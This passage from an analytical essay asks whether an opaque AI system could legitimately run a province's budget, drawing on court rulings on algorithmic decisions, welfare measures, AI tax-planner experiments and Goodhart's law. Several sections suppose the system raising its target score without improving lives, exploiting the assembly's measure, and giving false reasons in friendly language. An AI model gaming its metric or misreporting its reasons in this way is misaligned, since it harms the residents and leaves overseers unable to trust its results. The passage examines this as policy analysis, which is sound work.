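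Tucker thinks the voting requirement spreads power, makes disagreements public and lets members stop each other from replacing the legislature's goals with their own. The province could imitate this by buying systems from three suppliers and publishing where the systems' budgets differ. But if all three systems had learned from similar data, they could make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

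Democracies tolerate some power exercised with very little explanation. Tucker's example is bank supervision, where officials say they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition and often have vague or conflicting goals. The legislature can't judge their work until a bank has failed. He calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it conflicts with democratic values. The province could cite bank supervision as a precedent for its system, but Tucker regards that regime as a fault to correct.

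### What courts have required

Courts usually decide what a government owes to one person whose job or benefit is at stake, and seldom whether the government has the right to rule. They have disagreed about how much such a person must be able to find out.

In Houston, the school district used software called EVAAS to judge teachers by how much their students' test results improved compared with the Texas average. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. SAS, which owned the software, kept its workings secret even from the district. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas held that teachers had no meaningful way to ensure that their scores were calculated correctly. An expert for the teachers had failed to reproduce the scores despite having much more access than any teacher.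 Correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's score.

The court therefore let the teachers pursue their claim that the district had denied them due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the loss of their jobs. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. It said the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". So a government could use a fairly poor measure, but secrecy was a separate problem that evidence of the scores working well on average would not have solved.

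The district settled in October 2017, before a final judgment, agreeing to pay $237,000 in legal fees and stop using EVAAS, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It had ended its contract with SAS the year before.

The Houston ruling is less strict about opaque systems than it first appears. The court considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it correctly by its own method from the right data. The province could meet that standard by keeping an exact copy of its system and letting an independent expert run a family's file through it. If the system had cut the family's payment from 800 to 720 euros, the expert would also get 720. The family would know that nobody had mistyped its income, but not why its new address mattered. The ruling is strong evidence against secrecy but gives little guidance on patterns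 that nobody can follow.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, went further in February 2025. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it.

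The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The province can give this kind of counterfactual explanation for a benefit decision, but it may not be enough. It describes how the system behaves, while the court asked for the principles applied, and a learned system may have no principle that anyone could state. The court left such cases to national judges.

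A government can't necessarily escape these duties by having an official sign the result. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. That case concerned contracts with private companies, but a benefits officer who approves nearly every figure she receives relies on those figures in much the same way.

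Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. When someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even if an official makes the final decision. High-risk systems include those that help authorities decide who gets public benefits.

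Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 86 is separate from those duties but covers only high-risk systems, so anyone who relies on it before December 2027 will probably face a dispute about whether the postponement covers it too.

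France set the strictest standard of the three courts, and did so seven years before the EU ruling. A group of senators had challenged a law that let the administration make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. They argued that if an algorithm can revise its own rules, officials can't know which rules produced a decision. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), France's constitutional court upheld the law, but only because of its safeguards:

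- The decision has to state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics.
- The person can appeal to the administration, which must not rely on the algorithm alone when it reconsiders the case.
- The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The judges added that officials must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. They concluded that an algorithm can't be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the responsible authority's control and approval.

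This is only roughly a ban on self-learning algorithms, though people often describe it that way. Suppose the province trains its system once, tests it and then freezes it. The ban on unapproved revisions doesn't apply, because the system no longer revises anything. But the system still fails the duty to explain, because officials can't say in detail why the address counted. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, had proposed nearly the same wording about explaining decisions. Its stated purpose was to stop the administration from making automatic decisions with algorithms it can no longer control or explain, such as deep learning. That supports the stricter reading, though the judges never mention deep learning.

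The courts also treated trade secrets differently. The Houston court said the remedy was to drop the policy and leave the company's secrets alone. In France, if officials can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, they can't base a decision on it alone. The EU court lets a company show the secret to a judge or regulator, who then decides how much the customer may see. Under all three approaches, a government that buys a secret system can't defend its use simply by citing the supplier's secrecy.

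A family could use rulings like these to contest a decision about its benefits, but residents of a valley that lost its clinic would get little help from them. The Houston teachers had a legal interest in their jobs, the French safeguards cover decisions about individuals, and the GDPR covers personal data. A regional budget falls outside all three protections. Legal requirements are therefore strictest for decisions about individuals, where an opaque system could most easily work under published rules, and much weaker where the system sets priorities for everyone.

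### What the public accepts

Ordinary people may be more willing than judges to accept decisions that nobody can explain. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran three rounds of surveys about AI between March and August 2025. According to *This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, by Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota, the surveys consistently found that people believed AI chatbots could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

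Schmidt and Sorota, who oppose replacing democratic decisions with AI, don't give the question wording, the percentages or the samples, all of which are needed to interpret the results. A sample of keen chatbot users would probably favour chatbots more than the general population does. Politicians are also a low standard of comparison in some countries, since the same article notes that most adults across 12 high-income countries are dissatisfied with how their democracy works. Someone who thinks chatbots are mediocre and politicians are worse would give the same answer as someone enthusiastic about chatbots.

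The finding is also about skill, which is separate from the right to decide. A resident of the province could, without contradicting herself, think the system makes better budgets than the assembly, want the assembly to have the last word, and refuse to accept a cut in her own benefit without a reason. A survey that asked only who makes better budgets would make her look like a supporter of AI rule.

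An older survey by IE University in Spain came closer to asking about authority. It found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. In China, about 75 per cent of respondents liked the idea of replacing some politicians, according to Open Magazine's *AI and Democracy*. However, human members could outvote an AI that held only some of the seats, a check that the province's system lacks.

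Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that good performance doesn't guarantee that people will recognise power as rightful. He calls this recognition "legitimacy", which this report calls "perceived legitimacy". He thinks people also consider who made the rules, whether they can follow the reasons and whether they can challenge the result. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could therefore face a crisis of legitimacy.

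His main evidence is social media. Platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, but the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules for speech. This shows that a useful service can lose public trust, but it doesn't clearly separate objections to the companies' authority from objections to their performance. Many critics also thought the platforms spread falsehoods or harmed children, which are complaints about results. If the platforms had done neither, people might have cared much less about who ran them.

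Abiri has better support in the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler, who studied why people obey the law. People are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them, when the authority gives them a chance to be heard and explains the decision in a way that shows neutrality and respect. Abiri infers that people will see even an accurate AI decision as arbitrary if nobody can tell them why the system made it.

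This can be true even if the Collective Intelligence Project's results are right. Its respondents were judging chatbots in general, and presumably few had just lost a benefit because of one. The province's residents might like their system for two years, then turn against it when it closes a popular clinic and nobody can explain why.

To test whether good results can make up for missing reasons, researchers would have to vary the two separately. They could describe the province to four groups of people, telling two that life satisfaction had risen and two that it had stayed the same. Within each pair, one group would get a reason for a benefit cut and the other wouldn't. If people who heard about the rise accepted the unexplained cut as readily as the explained one, Abiri's claim would be in doubt, at least for decisions of that kind. If they accepted it much less readily, the province would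 have a political problem even with excellent results. A study that varied only the explanation couldn't answer the question, because an explanation might matter a great deal when results are poor and hardly at all when they are good.

Where explaining every output isn't feasible, Abiri would have governments publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and give people a predictable way to have those decisions reconsidered. The letters are the weak point when the system is opaque, because officials can't rely on the reasons a language model writes. A false reason in friendly language could raise acceptance as much as a true one. The survey results would then improve even though the family knew less than it thought.

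Abiri recognizes a related danger, "legitimacy-washing", in which rules and review boards exist for show. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made Chinese respondents see policies as more legitimate. This was true even of online censorship, although the effect was smaller than that of signs of fair treatment. Abiri concludes that legal form can help AI governance win acceptance. The finding also shows that a policy can gain acceptance without becoming more rightful, since putting censorship into proper legal form doesn't give the people it silences any way to object.

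Governments still have good reason to measure perceived legitimacy. If families stop reporting their income honestly because they resent the system, its data and decisions will get worse, which even a strict instrumentalist would care about. But a survey can't supply the authorisation Lazar and Slater ask for. If 700 out of 1,000 residents tell a pollster they approve of the province's system, they haven't authorised it. Nobody asked the other 999,000, and the people who answered knew their answers wouldn't decide anything.

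## Choosing the measure of welfare

Premise 3 of the argument from results is that the welfare measure tracks how well the governed are doing, even under pressure and over time. The invented province judges its system by mean life satisfaction, which rose from 6.8 to 7.0 over two years. If it had used income, health or the number of people in poverty, the same two years might have looked better or worse. So we should examine the choice of measure before asking how well a measure holds up under pressure.

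### What the main measures include

Governments most often measure welfare by income per head. They usually calculate it by dividing gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, by its population. This measure leaves out unpaid care, damage to nature and who gets the income. Simon Kuznets, one of the economists who designed national income accounts, warned that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from its income. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), written by an independent expert group, gives the example of Northern America, where GDP grew strongly between 2000 and 2020 but healthy life expectancy stagnated from the early 2010s and began to fall before the Covid-19 pandemic.

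Life satisfaction surveys let people judge their own lives. Britain's statistical office asks, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), health, relationships and work all matter a great deal for wellbeing. The survey therefore covers much that income doesn't, and no official has to decide what a friendship is worth. But the Treasury also reports that a third to a half of the differences in wellbeing between people are fixed, presumably because they are genetic. A cheerful tenant in a damp flat may give a higher score than a gloomy tenant in a dry one, even though the damp flat needs repairs and the dry one doesn't.

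British officials can convert these scores into money using the WELLBY, a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year. The housing charity HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the recommended value as £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. At £13,000, the province's gain of 0.2 points for a million people comes to 200,000 WELLBYs, or £2.6 billion a year. A point counts the same whoever gains it. About 1 per cent of the British population gave scores of 4 or less on all four official wellbeing questions. If the province raised the life satisfaction of 10,000 such people by two points each, the mean would rise by only 0.02.

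Health services often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one, so a treatment that gives a patient four more years at a quality of 0.75 produces three QALYs. This lets officials compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug, but a bus route would score almost nothing unless it helped people get medical care. Disturbingly, saving a healthy person who will live ten more years produces ten QALYs, while saving someone who will live just as long with a disability that puts their quality of life at 0.6 produces six. Many people think both have an equal claim to be saved.

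Capability-based indices follow the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that welfare depends on what people are able to do and be, such as living a long life or taking part in their community. He distrusted satisfaction as a measure because people with poor prospects often learn to want little. The best-known index of this kind, the Human Development Index, gives equal weight to life expectancy, schooling and income. The United Nations group calls equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary". The index also records what people have achieved, whereas Sen cared about everything they could have chosen, which is much harder to observe.

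### Three choices behind every measure

Whoever designs a measure has to decide what counts as welfare, whose welfare counts, and how gains and losses add up:

| Measure | What counts | Whose welfare counts | How gains and losses add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | Goods and services | Everyone in the country | A euro counts the same for rich and poor. |
| Mean life satisfaction | How people rate their lives | People who answer the survey | A point counts the same at 2 as at 8. |
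| QALYs | Length of life and health | Patients whom a treatment affects | A year in full health counts the same for everyone. |
| Human Development Index | Health, schooling and income | Everyone in the country | The three parts count equally, and inequality between people is ignored. |

An invented example shows how much the adding up can matter. A country has three equally large groups of people, with yearly incomes of 10, 30 and 80 thousand euros. The government can afford only one of two policies:

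| | Today | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes (thousand euros) | 10, 30, 80 | 10, 30, 95 | 14, 32, 80 |
| Mean income | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Geometric mean | 28.8 | 30.5 | 33.0 |
| People below a poverty line of 12 | a third | a third | none |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three incomes multiplied together. For policy B, it is $\sqrt[3]{14 \times 32 \times 80} \approx 33.0$. A 10 per cent rise counts the same whichever group gets it, so at today's incomes an extra euro for the poorest group counts eight times as much as an extra euro for the richest.

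Mean income is higher under A, but the geometric mean is higher and fewer people are poor under B. All of these figures are correct, so checking them again won't settle which policy is better. The government also chooses where to draw the poverty line. If it drew the line at 15 thousand, a third of the people would be poor under both policies.

Evidence can settle part of the dispute. The Treasury reports that income matters less for wellbeing as it increases. If every doubling of income raised life satisfaction by the same amount, mean life satisfaction would be higher under B, just as the geometric mean of income is. But someone who thinks that people are entitled to whatever they can earn could accept this finding and still prefer A.

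Nobody loses under either policy, so most people could agree that welfare rose. That agreement would end if policy A also took 3 thousand euros from the poorest group, leaving incomes of 7, 30 and 95. The mean would still rise, from 40 to 44, but the geometric mean would fall from 28.8 to 27.1. Whether welfare had risen would then depend on how much weight the poor should get, which is a question of values. Even an agreed rise would not be enough on Arneson's view, because the province's system may govern only if it does better than every feasible alternative. The comparison between A and B shows that the choice of average can decide which alternative is best.

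The result can reverse again depending on whose welfare the government counts. Suppose the poorest group consists of seasonal workers from abroad, and the government counts only citizens. The two remaining groups have 30 and 95 under A, and 32 and 80 under B, so A now ranks higher even on the geometric mean, by 53.4 to 50.6. Excluding the workers also removes poverty from the figures, although they are as poor as before.

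Survey averages have a similar gap. If 40,000 of the province's inhabitants who rated their lives at 2 moved away, mean life satisfaction would rise from 6.8 to 7.0 without anyone's life getting better. People not yet born can't answer a survey, so they count only if someone estimates their welfare and decides how far to discount it.

The province could let a system find the weights in the data, but the United Nations group warned that statistical methods of this kind leave the value judgements in these choices implicit. Asking experts or the public makes the judgements explicit, but the answers depend on how the questions are framed and who is asked. The group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators and recommended developing a few headline numbers to go with it, but its members couldn't agree on a headline number.

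A government can function without resolving that disagreement, because ministers can look at 31 indicators and argue about them. A dashboard is less useful for training an AI system by trial and error. The usual methods need a single number for the system to maximise, and whoever supplies it has to settle what the group left open.

### Equality times productivity

Researchers made this choice in two projects published in 2022. For *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a simulated economy where four or ten artificial workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses. An artificial planner set income tax rates at the start of each simulated year, and the revenue went back to the workers in equal shares. The workers and the planner learned by trial and error. The workers tried to get the most after-tax income for the least effort, and the planner tried to raise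 social welfare.

The researchers first had to define social welfare, and they tried two definitions. One was an average of the workers' utilities that gave more weight to low earners. The other was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity was total income, and equality was roughly one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

The planner's taxes did better than those set by a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal in a simpler economy. With four workers, the planner beat the formula by more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity and by more than 8 per cent on the average of utilities. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 and 2 per cent.

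Among the taxes that people had designed, Saez's formula always beat a simplified version of US federal income tax on average utility, but the US tax often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. Even in a simulation where they could measure everything, the researchers couldn't say which tax was better until they had chosen a definition of welfare.

Multiplying equality by productivity implies a precise view about fairness. Applied to the three income groups above, with mean income as productivity, it gives 26.1 for policy A and 27.3 for policy B. A euro for the poorest group counts five times as much as a euro for the richest, and a euro for the middle group counts three times as much. These weights depend only on who is richer than whom, so they would stay the same if the richest group earned 800 thousand euros instead of 80 thousand. Few voters would guess these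 weights from the words "equality times productivity", and they might not agree with them.

An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), compared the planner with a market without taxes. Equality was 47 per cent higher under the planner and productivity was 11 per cent lower. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 31 per cent (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Judged by total income alone, the same result is a loss of 11 per cent.

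The planner's tax schedule was also hard to justify to taxpayers. In one version of the economy, the schedule set the highest rates on middle incomes and much lower rates just above and below them. Zheng and colleagues write that the simulated economies were too complex to explain the schedules intuitively. They also say their conclusions are not for use in the real world.

### Training a system to win votes

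Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid choosing the objective themselves. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained a system to find a rule for sharing money that people would vote for.

The experiment used a game with four players and ten rounds. In every round each player received some coins and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule divided it among the players. One player always received ten coins, and the other three received between two and ten. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and the AI system searched for the rule that won the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people then played under the system's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which they wanted for a final paid game.

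The system's rule won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal division, 60.8 per cent against paying players in proportion to the coins they put in, and 54.5 per cent against paying them in proportion to the *share* of their own coins they put in. The system's rule also rewarded that share, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins. Against human referees who had practised winning votes, it won 63.3 per cent. In the most unequal games, however, it did no better than paying players in proportion to the share they put in.

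Measuring welfare by votes also requires choosing what counts, who counts and how much weight each person gets. In this case, each vote recorded which of two rules a player preferred after trying both. The voters were online participants in Britain and the United States. Each vote had the same weight, so a player whom a rule treated terribly counted no more than one who hardly cared. The researchers acknowledge that such a system could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

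One of their experiments shows that the minority's ability to withhold money kept the majority in check. They trained another system on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When incomes were unequal, this system learned to neglect the richest player and pay mainly the other three. The richest player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost money, so most people preferred the original rule. A small valley where many people are ill has nothing similar to withhold, so a system that the province trained to win votes could close the valley's clinic and lose very little.

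Koster and colleagues reject the idea that their results support "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep deciding which policies to implement. They also gave their system no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule simple enough to draw on a chart. A legislature could debate that rule before adopting it, so this work is better evidence for using AI to propose policies than for letting it govern.

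Later projects have made the simulated people more realistic. The *LLM Economist* (2025) used a language model to set taxes for 100 simulated workers, whose skills matched American survey data. *TaxAgent* (2025), which also relies on a language model, also reportedly beat Saez's formula in a simulation. The definition of welfare has changed less. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) still defines it as productivity multiplied by equality. The DeepMind group's *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) changed the aim from winning votes to sharing out a common resource so that people would keep replenishing it.

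*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from both of the original projects, describes the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. It notes that the original AI Economist taxed every income level at more than 50 per cent and some lower incomes at up to 80 per cent, which voters seem unlikely to accept. It also says that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership.

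### Letting citizens choose the measure

A defender of the province could reply that citizens should choose the measure and leave only the means to the system. The economist Robin Hanson proposes a similar division, which he calls futarchy, in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013). Under futarchy, elected representatives define national welfare and oversee its measurement, while betting markets choose the policies.

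Suppose somebody proposes a new bus network. Some traders bet on what the welfare score will be if the government builds the network, and others bet on what the score will be if it doesn't. If the prices imply a score of 6.9 with the network and 6.8 without it, the government builds it and cancels the bets about not building it. In the province, the AI system would replace the traders.

Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines a way of judging values with a way of gathering information, and that he wants to replace only the way it gathers information. This is a serious answer to part of Estlund's objection that expertise doesn't make anyone the boss, because the experts would not choose the goals. Hanson also wants independent agencies to measure welfare, with enough duplication to deter corruption, and courts that can strike down some changes to the definition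 of welfare. The province has no such safeguards. Even with them, a system that the government rewards for a score may find ways to raise the score without improving anyone's life.

A review of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* points out that Hanson also assumes people can tell afterwards which nations did better. That is easy when one country is peaceful and prosperous and the other is starving, but much harder for the policy choices a budget office usually faces, where the answer depends on the measure of welfare.

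Voting on the measure may not produce a winner. Suppose a third of voters rank poverty first, life satisfaction second and health third. Another third rank life satisfaction first, health second and poverty third, and the rest rank health first, poverty second and life satisfaction third. Two thirds then prefer poverty to life satisfaction, two thirds prefer life satisfaction to health, and two thirds prefer health to poverty. If the measures are voted on two at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Ordinary elections have this problem too, but voters in them can change course when they dislike a particular policy, while a vote on the measure commits them to thousands of decisions they haven't seen.

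If voters can foresee the decisions, the vote on a measure becomes a vote on policy rather than on values in general. In the three-group example, the poorest and middle groups both earn more under B. Once they know that the geometric mean leads to B, they can vote for it to get B, whatever they think of it as a measure of welfare. The richest group can likewise vote for mean income to get the policy it prefers.

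The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated as easily as futarchy requires. People often find out what they value only when they see what they would have to give up. The province's voters might choose shorter waiting times as their goal and then learn that the quickest way to shorten them is to close every village clinic and staff one large hospital. Many would say they hadn't meant that. They could add a rule about distance, but the next plan might separate elderly couples or leave the hospital without anyone who speaks the local dialect. Voters who correct the goal every time are making the decisions themselves, but if they can correct it only every four years, they have to live with results they never intended.

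Much of politics is about deciding which goals to pursue, not how best to reach goals that everyone already has. The United Nations dashboard includes unpaid housework, violence by partners and loneliness, none of which GDP was designed to capture. People had to argue that these were public concerns before statisticians had a reason to count them. A system trained in 1950 to maximise national income could have done so very well without ever flagging domestic violence as a problem.

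Futarchy allows such arguments, since representatives can change the definition of welfare. But people can't see what the definition lacks unless they know what the system is giving up. If the province's system is opaque, its inhabitants will notice an omission only after the harm is visible, and even then they may not connect the harm with the measure.

### What no index contains

The United Nations group says that torture, forced disappearances and extrajudicial killings "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics". A government can and should count such crimes, but the count doesn't establish how much extra income would make up for one of them. The group therefore wants legal commitments, monitoring and strong institutions alongside its indicators.

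WELLBYs lack those protections. Suppose a government locks up ten innocent people for a year without trial, and each loses five points of life satisfaction. The loss is 50 WELLBYs, worth £650,000 at the British value. In a province of one million people, this lowers the mean by 0.00005 points, which no survey could detect, and any policy that raised everyone's life satisfaction by slightly more than that for a year would outweigh it.

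Hanson could reply that his measure of welfare may include actions as well as outcomes, so voters could subtract points for every unlawful imprisonment. But if the penalty is 0.01 points per prisoner, a policy that unlawfully imprisons ten people and raises life satisfaction by 0.15 points still passes. If no gain can outweigh the penalty, it is effectively a ban, and someone has to decide whether a particular imprisonment breaks it. The prisoner will want to be heard before that decision is made, so the government needs a court, and adjusting the index cannot replace one.

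Procedures are also hard to score because surveys measure what people perceive or feel. The United Nations dashboard includes confidence in the civil service and satisfaction with public services, but these are closer to measures of perceived legitimacy than of legitimacy itself. The Treasury lists the ability to influence decisions among the things that affect wellbeing, so if people no longer had a say, a life satisfaction survey would probably pick up some of the loss, but only the part they felt. A woman whose appeal was thrown away unread may be just as satisfied with her life as before if she believes that an officer considered it carefully.

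Governments can protect rights better by treating them as limits on what a system may do than by adding them to its score. They would first rule out the options that violate a right, then compare the rest by the measure the public has chosen. In the province, no budget could then cut a family's benefit without a hearing, even if spending the money for hearings on clinics would have raised mean life satisfaction more.

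## What happens when the measure becomes the target

Suppose everyone in the province accepts mean life satisfaction as the right measure, with rights as limits on what the system may do. If the developers train the system to raise that number, the training can make it a less reliable measure of how people's lives are going. Premise 3 of the argument from results requires the measure to stay reliable under such training.

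### From monetary targets to a general law

The best-known statement of the problem came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Of the several ways to count money, each bank tended to pick the one that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock could explain some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the counts the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it to control something.

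This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned online text that appears to be Goodhart's own account. He meant the line as a half-serious aside and based it on a few observations rather than a theory. Most people now know it in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to the account, authorities who set a target also want to be seen to meet it, so they may ignore manipulation by the people they regulate. An assembly that had staked its reputation on the province's system would be tempted to do the same.

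The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, and may have done so first. It holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. In the 1960s the sociologist Jerome Skolnick described American police forces under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many confessed to some they hadn't committed. The practice improved the figures, but it also distorted sentencing, because people who admitted to more crimes got lighter sentences.

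### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people value, as the survey score stands in for welfare. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a proxy and a goal can break.

The *regressional* kind can occur without any mistake or bad intention. An imperfect proxy is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error that raises the score. Suppose the province tries 50 bus timetables in 50 districts and copies the one from the highest-scoring district. That timetable is probably better than most, but the district's score was probably also raised by a good harvest or an unusually cheerful sample of respondents. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no choice of measure can avoid this.

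*Extremal* failure happens when pursuing a high score pushes conditions beyond the range in which the score tracks what it is meant to measure. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. In the province, district means have always been between 6 and 7.5, and higher-scoring districts do have better housing and health. If the system pushed one district to 9.5, nobody would know from experience what that score meant. It might be high because people were flourishing or because clinics were handing out tranquillisers.

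In the *causal* kind, someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades, for example, hasn't taught them anything. If people in the province answer more cheerfully in June than in November, the system could move the survey to June and raise the mean without improving anyone's life.

*Adversarial* failure occurs when other people exploit a measure for their own ends. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Once clinic managers notice that their funding depends on survey scores, they may coach patients on how to answer. The assembly also rewards the system for a score, so the system could exploit the assembly's measure in the same way.

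### Choosing the best of 1,000 budgets

The regressional effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the system compares 1,000 possible budgets. Each has a true effect on welfare, $G$, and a measured effect, $M$, which includes an error, $E$:

$$M = G + E$$

Let $G$ and $E$ be independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $M$ has variance 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning budget scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Its expected true value is

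$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,M = \frac{M}{2}$$

or about 2.3. The other half of the score is luck. An official who could see true welfare directly would find a budget worth 3.2, so the error costs the province nearly a point of real welfare as well as exaggerating the result.

The winning budget's expected true value of 2.3 is still a gain, and it is higher than the 1.1 expected with only 10 budgets to choose from. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this kind of overestimate the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In this example, halving every score corrects the province's claim but doesn't improve the choice, because the same budget still has the highest score. The choice can change only if some budgets have more reliable scores than others.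 For example, a budget that scores 4 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2, while one that scores 5 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of only 1.25.

All this depends on the errors being normally distributed. Very large values are so rare in a normal distribution that a score of 10 most likely consists of about 5 points of welfare and 5 of error, because two fairly large values are more likely than one twice as large. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning mostly small but occasionally enormous, a score of 10 most likely comes from an ordinary budget with one huge error.

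Suppose that 1 budget in 200 has a data fault that adds anything from 10 to 1,000 points to its score. A search through 1,000 budgets has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such fault, and the budget with the biggest fault will almost certainly score highest. Its expected true value is about 0, so the search does no better on average than picking a budget at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if a measure's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the measure's top values, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse result.

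The scale for life satisfaction stops at 10, so the mean can't be wrong by 1,000 points. This limits the damage, but even a one-point error would be five times the province's whole gain of 0.2 points.

### What nobody measures

An accurate measure can also do harm if it covers only part of what matters. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how people respond when an employer can measure some of their tasks much better than others. Rewarding the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. A nurse might spend 25 hours a week changing dressings and 15 talking to frightened patients. If the clinic starts paying her for each dressing, every hour of conversation costs her money. She will probably talk less, and her patients may get worse care even though the count of dressings is accurate.

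Adding more measures doesn't solve this. Neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*).

Even an AI system that never gets tired has to choose between measured and unmeasured work, because the province's budget is limited. A euro spent on whatever raises survey answers can't also be spent on something the survey doesn't measure, such as flood defences that nobody will need for another twenty years.

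### Hospital targets and school tests

Governments have turned measures into targets many times. From 2001 the Department of Health scored each public health care organisation in England on about 50 kinds of target and published the result as a single star rating. Under this approach, which Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", managers whose organisations did badly ran a higher risk of losing their jobs.

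The reported results were excellent. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40 per cent in 1999–2000, but three years later even the worst reached nearly 70 per cent. In March 2003 practically nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, while in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of waiting patients had.

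Many organisations had also gamed the targets. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, and a chart of such a service's times shows a suspicious spike just before the limit. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of arrival. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey reported being seen that quickly.

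One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an underestimate. The case illustrates Holmström and Milgrom's point because new patients did get their appointments sooner.

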